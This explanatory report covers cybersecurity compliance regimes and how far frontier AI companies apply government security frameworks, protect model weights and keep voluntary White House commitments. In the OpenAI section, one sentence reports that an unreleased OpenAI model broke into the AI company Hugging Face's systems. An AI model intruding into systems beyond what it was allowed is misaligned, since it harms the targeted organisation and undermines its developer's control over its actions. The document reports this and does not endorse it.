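Electricity companies share power when demand is high or equipment fails, so a company that neglects its own equipment can cut off its neighbours' customers. In 1965 a failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them.

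Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC had no legal authority to make them. More blackouts followed. The largest, in 2003, cut off electricity to about 50 million people, and American and Canadian investigators found that the Ohio company where it began had broken several of NERC's rules. One of the causes was overgrown trees touching power lines.

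NERC itself had been asking Congress for stronger powers, which makes sense for an industry body whose careful members suffer when others are careless. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards mandatory and allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke them. The industry still drafts the standards, including those on cybersecurity, and a federal regulator approves them.

A binding law came 40 years after the first blackout, and only after a series of very visible failures. The law left the industry with a large say in how strict the rules would be. A 2019 GAO review, cited by Mitch and colleagues, found that the mandatory cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover the practices NIST recommended.

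### Rules enforced by the payment card industry

After widespread fraud, the major payment card companies agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which contains 12 requirements for protecting card data. Although it is a private standard, it shows how an industry can enforce security on its own members without a new law.

The card companies set terms for the banks that process payments, and the banks pass these on in their contracts with shops. A shop that breaks the terms may face fines or higher fees, or lose the ability to accept cards. The system works because a few card companies control something that almost every seller needs, and because those companies lose money to fraud themselves.

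Merchants, banks and payment processors also handle similar data, so the standard can be quite specific. A company can still use a different safeguard if it can show that the safeguard achieves the same purpose. The organization that writes the standard regularly learns operational lessons from a board of advisers from banks, merchants and processors.

Enforcement has been weaker in practice. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao, who ran the tests of scanning tools described earlier, also scanned 1,203 shopping websites for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They found that 86 per cent of the sites had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers examined the websites instead of asking the owners.

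### The Cybersecurity Framework and its uncertain uptake

NIST's CSF began without any of these incentives. In 2012 the US Senate failed to pass a bill on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. In February 2013 President Obama directed NIST by executive order to develop a voluntary framework with industry. NIST asked for written comments, held five workshops around the country, and published a draft that October and version 1.0 in February 2014.

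The CSF was easy to adopt because it pointed to existing standards, so a company could match it to controls it already had. A company could also complete this mapping and claim adoption without changing its security.

Federal agencies have had to use the CSF since 2017, under an order from President Trump. Private use is much harder to establish. In an often-quoted estimate, the consultancy Gartner put it at 30 per cent of American organisations in 2015 and forecast that it would reach 50 per cent by 2020. Schoemaker calls the CSF the "de facto standard" worldwide and credits the government's buying power, citing a NIST summary of public comments from 2022. People who send comments to NIST are more likely than most to use its framework, so the summary cannot show how common it is.

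The government has done little to measure how many organisations have adopted the CSF. GAO reported in 2020 that only two of the nine agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had developed a way to measure adoption in their sectors. Even an accurate count of adopters would combine organisations that run their security through the CSF with others that only filled in a CSF spreadsheet once. The CSF is clearly well known, and many organisations say they use it, but it is unclear how many have implemented it or across which systems.

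### Where compliance regimes break down

Mitch and colleagues compared American regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence. They count seven regimes in their summary but list eight in the table that introduces them. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identify four elements that a regime needs and find that compliance suffers when any one is weak.

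| Element | Example of weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity: authority, staff and expertise | HIPAA's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 people at one point | Fewer people had to handle a sharply growing number of breaches and complaints |
| Institutional capacity | FedRAMP could not keep up with applications, according to a 2024 audit | Some agencies used uncertified cloud services |
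| Security requirements | The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade | Some plants found the guidance irrelevant |
| Verification | Scanning tools for the card industry missed known flaws | Insecure businesses received certificates |
| Enforcement | NERC could not penalise electricity companies before 2005 | Some companies did not fully follow the standards |

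Several of these failures stem from a lack of money and staff. Regulators with too few investigators can't visit everyone, so they have to choose whom to inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes plant operators report performance figures and security events, then sends inspectors to the sites with the worst records. Health officials combine random audits with investigations of complaints and reported breaches. A 2024 review by the health department's inspector general found that the HIPAA audits covered too little to judge whether organisations were protecting electronic records.

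Regulators seldom use their strongest penalties. In most of the cases, an organisation that falls short first gets a chance to agree a plan and fix the problem, and inspectors often give it advice. The Orange Book's evaluators, by contrast, were wary of telling companies how to repair a design. Publicity can also put pressure on companies, even without a fine. The health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a public website, known in the industry as the "wall of shame".

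The burden is heaviest for small companies. Some clinics struggled with HIPAA's risk assessments because they had nobody with the right expertise, and some small firms have given up defence work because of the security rules. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity, and involving the affected companies in writing them. Companies are more likely to accept rules they helped to shape, and they know which rules will be impractical. But they may also use that influence to keep the rules weaker, as with the electricity standards.

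The study provides much more evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how well the covered organisations resisted attacks to tell which regime protects best. They also chose their cases for variety, and the regimes differ in industry, threats and politics, so the handful of cases can show how a regime fails but cannot isolate the effect of any one element.

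### Does adoption reduce breaches?

The UK government runs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering five basic technical controls, and reports that organisations with those controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The controls probably explain some of the difference, since they block common attacks. But organisations that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with, and a simple comparison can't separate the two effects.

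In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson modelled how long American health care organisations went before a security failure. Organisations that had invested in security before suffering a breach failed less often than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller where outside pressure had prompted the spending, perhaps because those organisations bought what an inspector would look for. The study gives only indirect evidence about whether a mandate would work, because it measured security investments rather than the adoption of a particular framework and did not assign organisations to groups at random.

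## How far do AI companies apply government security controls to their own systems?

Frontier developers mostly protect their models with controls they designed themselves, and some hire auditors to check their wider security against private standards. Government frameworks appear mainly in services for federal agencies, encryption, documents that companies publish to satisfy Californian or European law, and brief references to NIST guidance. It is hard to find a public statement from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI that it applies a full government catalogue of controls, such as SP 800-53, to the systems where it trains its most capable models.

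Most of the evidence comes from the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to their models' dangerous capabilities. Mitch and colleagues, citing a review by SSR Research and Development, report that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of sources. The government sources were SP 800-53 and the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely. The others were SOC 2, an audit standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; and a RAND report on protecting model weights. These citations don't show which controls the companies put in place.

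California's Senate Bill 53 gives these policies some legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights. But the law lets each company choose its controls, so a developer that makes vague promises takes on few specific obligations.

### RAND's five security levels

Several companies describe their security goals on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which comes from RAND, a research institute, rather than from a government. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), grading each level by the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop.

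| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | What the six companies say |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No company presents this as a goal |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Google DeepMind recommends it at its first thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Google DeepMind recommends it for models that greatly speed up AI research; Microsoft and xAI describe similar attackers |
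| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend it for the whole industry at higher capabilities |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No company sets it as a requirement |

RAND also suggested measures for reaching each level, but Mitch and colleagues describe these as preliminary. Implementing them therefore doesn't prove that a company has reached SL3, and someone still has to judge whether its security would stop ten skilled criminals with a million dollars.

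Some companies' security levels are easy to confuse with RAND's because their names are similar. Anthropic's "ASL-3" is a level on the company's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a "security level 3" that should withstand concerted attempts with state support. RAND would place that degree of protection at SL4 or higher.

People also disagree about whether SL4 would be enough. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will involve, objected to a plan for defences that would stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. The commenter thought a state would make it a top priority to steal a system that could transform the economy. That seems right for the most capable models, but nobody has shown how to run a commercial AI company at SL5.

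### Anthropic

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its new model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the measures included two-party authorisation, limits on outbound bandwidth and restrictions on the software that staff computers can run. Two-party authorisation closely resembles the dual-authorisation control in SP 800-53, AC-3(2).

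Bandwidth limits work because weights are very large files. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the theft would take three months, which gives defenders much longer to notice.

Anthropic said it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers included criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the new protections, it amended a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The company called this a minor revision, but it looks larger, since a state that wants the weights may well try to recruit somebody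 who already has access to them.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started an argument about a related gap. Anthropic's models run on servers owned by cloud companies, and the critic thought that a standard meant to protect against corporate spies should also protect against those companies' staff and executives. Someone replying from Anthropic's side said the policy excludes that threat, citing the May footnote, and doubted that cloud companies would approve theft from their partners. The critic read the same text differently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing who at the cloud companies can access the model weights.

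Anthropic has since changed its policy, which used to commit it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry but commits the company itself to less. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because careful developers would otherwise fall behind and careless ones would lead the industry.

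The argument applies more strongly to a pause in development than to security. If one company pauses, a rival can build the same model anyway, but better protection makes a company's weights harder to steal whatever its rivals do. Strict security still slows research, so the argument applies to it in part.

The company's timetable is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the thresholds at which it recommends SL4. Its deadline for a "strong majority" of its listed major security improvements is 1 July 2027. It has also tested how much productivity it would lose by working on networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026 it doubted that such isolation was feasible within one or two years. By October it had a prototype and planned to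 run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had given little attention to the corresponding physical security.

Government frameworks play a small part here. In an older post, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic wrote that it was implementing NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing secure software. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its Transparency Hub that it is certified under a private standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so the certificate gives little indication of whether a thief could copy the model weights.

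Anthropic's own disclosures show that a real safeguard can cover less than readers assume. In August 2026, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's risk assessment. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, but the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

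Outsiders have found gaps too. In late March 2026, security researchers discovered that anyone with the right web addresses could open nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's content management system. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The mistake was elementary, though it exposed publicity material rather than model weights.

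### OpenAI

OpenAI relies mostly on private standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme aligned with four ISO standards for information security and privacy, and reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a Type II audit, an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months instead of on a single day. The programme covers model weights, which OpenAI protects with encryption, monitoring, multifactor authentication and approval by several people.

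Outside auditors have therefore checked part of the programme. However, a company chooses which systems an ISO certificate or SOC 2 report covers, and OpenAI does not state in the framework whether either covers its research clusters. OpenAI mentions NIST's AI Risk Management Framework only as one of several influences on its approach to risk.

OpenAI published the document on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The document's headings on weights, access to models, insiders and assurance closely follow the security appendix of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has therefore publicly mapped its security more clearly to this European framework than to any other official one.

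OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the policy before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, it announced that its upcoming system Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the policy at that point, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

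### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies give less detail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies included measures to protect model weights.

Google DeepMind matches each dangerous capability to a RAND security level. It recommends SL2 once a model could give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SL2 would stop a lone professional but probably not a criminal syndicate. Anthropic, by contrast, aims to stop criminal groups at a broadly similar capability. Google DeepMind may well exceed its own minimum. Mitch and colleagues note that Google strengthened its security when a Gemini model approached the threshold for helping with damaging cyber attacks.

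Microsoft promises to protect models with high-risk capabilities against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It lists encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated attacks as safeguards, with outside testers where appropriate. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, but concedes the industry has more work to do before such security is effective.

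Meta limits access to its highest-risk models to a few experts and promises to protect them against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition weakens the promise considerably because it excludes security that costs too much. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, goes further and claims that its security is already sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That part of its policy cites no named framework or outside assessment to support the claim.

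The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) gives the dates of several of these policies but lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

| Company and policy | Outside frameworks named | Systems covered | Depth visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026, and related pages | NIST's software framework, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, RAND levels | Weights and development systems, with gaps in monitoring | Own controls implemented; ISO/IEC 42001 verified; SL4 only recommended |
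| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Four ISO security and privacy standards, SOC 2, NIST's AI RMF, the EU code | Company programme that includes weights; scope of certificates not stated | AI RMF cited; EU code mapped; ISO 27001 and SOC 2 verified |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | RAND levels | Models that reach set capabilities | Mapped, as recommendations |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | A share of the mixture that Mitch and colleagues describe | Models at high or critical risk | Cited; own controls promised |
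| Meta, version 1.1, July 2025 | None in its security tiers | Models at moderate, high or critical risk | Own controls promised |
| xAI, August 2025 | None in its security statement | "Critical model information" | Own claim of implementation |

Amazon provides the clearest example of a NIST standard protecting model data. It encrypts that data with keys from a service certified under FIPS 140-2, NIST's standard for cryptographic equipment. Accredited laboratories test the equipment against the standard.

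### What a FedRAMP authorisation covers

OpenAI has adopted one government framework in depth, and the adoption is well documented. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which programmers use to build on its models, had received a Moderate authorisation under FedRAMP 20x, a faster route through the FedRAMP programme.

Under the older route, a provider writes long documents explaining how it meets each control, and an assessor checks them. Under FedRAMP 20x, the provider instead submits evidence on "key security indicators", which are short statements of security outcomes. For example, if an indicator requires strong login checks for every administrator, a provider could write a script that queries its account system each day and reports any administrator without them. The assessor can examine the script, and officials can see the results over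 time instead of relying on a written description that may be out of date.

FedRAMP (2026) tested the method at the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. By 27 April it had authorised a first group of services and six more providers. It concluded that providers could fit automated checks into their existing tools, and that security teams had escaped "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". FedRAMP was evaluating its own pilot, which may have made its conclusions more favourable. More worryingly, it also reported that assessors were unclear about how deeply and widely they should test. If the script behind an automated check misses a group of accounts, the check can still report perfect results for the rest.

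The authorisation provides good evidence about the security of the service that agencies use, and probably some about the security of model weights. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 inside the authorised environment, where the servers need a copy of the model's weights to run it. The controls on administrators and networks there presumably protect those weights as well as the agencies' data.

FedRAMP's impact levels reflect the harm that a breach of government information would cause. An attacker who copies the weights of a dangerous model could harm the public without accessing any government information. A Moderate rating therefore gives no assurance that a company's defences would stop the attackers that RAND's security levels SL3 and SL4 are meant to stop.

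Training clusters fall outside the assessment unless they handle federal data or could affect its security, even though they may hold more capable models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI may use the same login system and security staff for the clusters and the government service, in which case some of the assessment's evidence also applies to the clusters. It may also run a separate system with looser controls for researchers. The company's announcement is no evidence either way. Because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, securing the government service does little to protect a model whose weights are also on a poorly guarded research server.

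### Guidance written for AI systems

Developers have a reasonable excuse for not following detailed government controls for AI, because NIST hasn't finished writing them. Its Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes to AI. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow.

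The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the framework, NIST proposes a priority from 1 to 3 and explains what is different about AI. For example, it advises organisations to keep an inventory of their models, agents and datasets, and to check the origin of training data as carefully as they check software. Where AI changes nothing, the draft refers readers to standard practice. Much of this advice suits businesses that buy AI better than those that build frontier models.

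The SP 800-53 overlays should eventually be more specific. NIST's concept paper proposed five sets of controls, for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Security specialists who spoke to ClearanceJobs generally welcomed the idea because many organisations already know SP 800-53. One of them, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni, wanted the use cases defined more closely. She pointed out that error rates can be measured directly for some kinds of predictive AI but not for others. James McQuiggan of KnowBe4, which sells security training, thought NIST had neglected employees' behaviour and the needs of small firms.

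All of them were reacting to a proposal. The overlay for developers, which matters most for model weights, was still only a plan in October 2026, so no frontier developer can implement it yet.

Britain has moved faster, publishing a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and include tracking and protecting AI assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, and monitoring system behaviour. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers in other countries can cite the ETSI documents in contracts without adopting a British government document.

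There is little public evidence that frontier developers use the code. It does not appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework or in the policy passages on weight security that METR collected. But large developers probably already meet most of its provisions, because it sets a baseline for the whole AI supply chain. For the same reason, a company's claim to comply would be little evidence that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

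### Why companies keep their defences secret

Anthropic says it removes some details from the public version of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The second reason is sound, because an attacker who knows which clusters lack monitoring, or how much data can leave the network before an alarm sounds, can plan around the defences.

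Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold everything else. Cryptographers hold that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows its design. A company's network changes too often for that principle to apply fully. But Anthropic has disclosed sensitive measures, including its plan to set traps with fake model weights, evidently judging that attackers would gain little from knowing about them. It also shares the unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee, so the redactions offer limited protection against a state that can recruit one of them.

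A company could publish which security framework it applied, whether the assessment included research clusters, who carried it out and when. These facts would help outsiders far more than they would help a thief. Yet Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has only about one page on its "notable security controls" out of more than a hundred.

Confidential review would also meet the companies' concern about public disclosure. Federal agencies can examine the evidence behind OpenAI's authorisation through a restricted portal, without the company having to make it public. The argument for secrecy does not rule out a developer giving officials similar access to evidence about its training clusters.

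## Do AI companies carry out the risk frameworks and commitments they accept from governments?

Since 2023, AI companies have made several sets of voluntary promises to the US government about AI risk, and they have kept some much better than others. Public evidence that companies kept their promises is strongest where doing so also helps them sell their products, such as describing what a model can do. The evidence is weak for protecting model weights and sharing information with officials. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is well known, but there is little evidence about what companies do with it.

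### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It covers security, reliability, privacy, fairness and whether people can understand how a system reaches its results. It divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Suppose a bank wants a language model to help its staff decide who gets a loan. Under Govern, the bank writes its policies and decides who is responsible for the system. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those problems. Measure 2.11, for example, covers fairness and bias, so the bank would compare the model's advice on different groups of applicants and record the results. Under Manage, it decides which problems to fix and how. Manage 4.1 covers the period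 after launch, when the bank should monitor the system, hear appeals, respond to incidents and have a plan for retiring it.

Suppose the tests show that the model wrongly advises rejection for 4 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 2 per cent in another. The AI RMF gives the bank good reason to record the gap and put somebody in charge of it. But it sets no limit on the gap, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A frontier developer could likewise follow every step, conclude that its model slightly raises the chance of a biological attack, and release it anyway.

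Regulators in some other industries do set limits on risk. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, point out that designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They want AI regulators to set similar limits and make developers prove that they stay within them. Their examples include limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

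Such limits would be hard to apply. The table of examples gives no time period, and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year is quite different from the same chance per model released. Reactor engineers can also base their estimates on records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI-enabled attacks. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. NIST's approach avoids false precision, but it also sets no limit that a company could fail to meet.

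NIST doesn't certify companies under the AI RMF. A company that wants a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard under which Anthropic is certified. Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard lists 38 controls and that accredited bodies typically issue three-year certificates with annual audits. Colorado's original AI law would have recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court, much as Ohio does with cybersecurity frameworks, but the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026, before it took effect.

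### Evidence on uptake

Dhiman describes the AI RMF as "widely adopted" but gives no figure. That is better than giving one, because an adoption figure deserves little trust unless somebody asked a known sample of organisations what they do with the framework. Even a proper survey would need to separate companies that have read the framework from those that have changed how they work.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites research on large companies in 2022, before NIST published the AI RMF. In that research, 76 per cent of companies reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing people to work on it or speaking publicly about it. Only 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 per cent reported keeping a log of incidents. These figures cannot measure uptake of the framework, but they show that public commitments were far more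 common than routine record-keeping before it was published.

Dotan and colleagues thought that companies were implementing good practice sporadically and selectively "at best". They also saw that the AI RMF gave outsiders, such as investors, no way to judge a company's progress. They therefore turned it into a questionnaire of 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". An evaluator scores each statement and notes the evidence. Companies can skip statements that don't yet apply, so a company isn't marked down for not monitoring a system it is still designing.

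The paper proposes a way to measure adoption but contains no scores for the industry. Drafts were tried out with start-up leaders, investors and ethics specialists, including some of the NIST staff who had worked on the AI RMF. One start-up worried that it would score badly because it had never turned its practices into written company policies. The complaint is fair, because many schemes of this kind assume that policies come before practice, and in a small company it can be the other way round.

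Frontier developers' visible adoption of the AI RMF is shallow, and OpenAI only cites it. A company might use the framework heavily in its risk department without saying so, but outsiders can't tell.

### A stress test with simulated employees

The AI RMF might make little difference even at companies that know about it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked for the point at which adoption fails. They gave the framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, and told it to act as one of four people at a consumer lending company: a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager or the person who runs the AI system.

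The lender used either a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications or a language-model "copilot" that helps staff assess them. The simulated employee had to deal with one of three problems: a borderline applicant had received a rejection with weak reasons, lending patterns appeared to disadvantage a legally protected group, or staff had come to rely too much on the system. The experiment produced five answers for each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three problems, or 120 answers in total.

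In a separate step, a language model scored the answers on two criteria. The first was whether the proposed work had "governance value", meaning that it would help the company notice a problem, make a decision or correct something. The second was whether the work would plausibly reduce risk, which required a concrete way of making harm less likely or less severe. For example, a monthly report might show how often staff paste the copilot's reasoning straight into a rejection letter. The report has governance value if it reaches an executive who can act on it, but it reduces risk only if the executive then changes something, perhaps by making staff write their own reasons before they see the copilot's.

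| System | Answers | With governance value | With plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Copilot | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 57 | 22 |

All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role and turning the AI RMF into suitable tasks. Rank made the biggest difference to governance value. All 30 answers from senior executives achieved it, compared with 18 of 30 from business-line executives, six from middle managers and three from system owners. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority, because the people who work closest to a system tend to notice trouble first but cannot pause the system or pay for a repair.

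Risk reduction also depended on the kind of system. A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and test results, so the lender knows what to measure and adjust. The copilot's risks come partly from the people using it, since it may influence which facts they notice and how they justify a decision they believe is their own. In the 20 answers about staff gradually coming to rely too much on the copilot, the simulated employees usually described the problem well, and seven answers had governance value, but none met the bar for risk reduction.

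The study's design partly explains this result. The scorer could credit risk reduction only where it had already found governance value, so it could not find risk reduction more often than governance value. Executives also have more authority than system owners by definition. The statistical tests describe a language model's output, not the behaviour of lenders, and Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that nobody has validated the scoring. They add that real employees would probably know less about who has the authority to make each decision, in which case real companies would do worse.

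The study is more useful as a hypothesis about where to look for signs of adoption. General-purpose models resemble the copilot more than the scoring model, because much of the harm they could do depends on how people use them. If the pattern holds, a frontier developer could complete a lot of AI RMF paperwork without becoming safer. A better sign of adoption would be an engineer reporting a problem and someone with authority delaying a release because of it.

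### The 2023 White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns eight older, voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made them in July 2023. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and mark AI-made audio and images so that others can recognise them. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and disease.

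The July commitments gave companies considerable latitude. They applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, which excluded GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The government also set up no way to monitor compliance. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 decisions and agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team then settled the rest. Since trained scorers disagreed about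 a quarter of the time, the companies could easily have read the promises differently too.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports on carrying out such commitments, but its members also have the most to report, and several of the other companies hardly build models.

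Some of the points were easy to earn. Companies with no audio or image models received full marks for labelling audio and images, which gave them four of the 30 points. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by NIST's AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI). They also all reported on what their models can do, which sellers normally do anyway.

The companies scored much lower on sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, for signing agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models. Wang and colleagues did not count testimony to Congress or sales to agencies. They required evidence that officials had received something the public had not, so a company that briefed officials privately and never disclosed it would score zero.

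### Two scores for weight security

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, but the paper reports their average score as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points, so 17 per cent corresponds to eight points and 22.9 per cent to 11.

| Company | Secure storage | Programme to detect insider threats | Access limited to staff who need it |
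|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Palantir | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ten others, including Meta and Nvidia | No | No | No |

The whole difference comes from Palantir, which sells data software to governments and businesses. It gets all three points in the paper's detailed table, but elsewhere Wang and colleagues list it among 11 companies that scored zero and report that no company received full marks. The overall average rounds to 53 per cent either way. The big developers, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, earned eight of their 18 possible points, or 44 per cent, in both versions. The 17 per cent figure is therefore misleading for the companies whose weights a thief would most want, although 44 per cent is still poor.

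A "No" in the table means that the search found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues stress that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, since only the commitment on public reporting required it, and that too much detail about security could help attackers. They also note that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three points, so the others could probably say more without much danger. A "Yes" does not always show that a measure works, since Anthropic earned its point for having an insider-threat programme, regardless of how well the programme detects threats.

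The scores are now two years old. OpenAI has since said that several people must approve access to its model weights, and Meta has promised to restrict its highest-risk models to a few experts, so both would probably score higher today. The later comparisons by METR and the Future of Life Institute cover companies' own safety policies rather than the 2023 commitments, so they do not update these scores.

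Companies' accounts of their own progress were sometimes generous. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, although the White House text had a separate commitment on public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken (a "mapping" in security framework terms), so critics can check specific claims.

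Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, tailored to each company's role in the industry, and publicly verifiable. The next set of commitments only partly followed this advice.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

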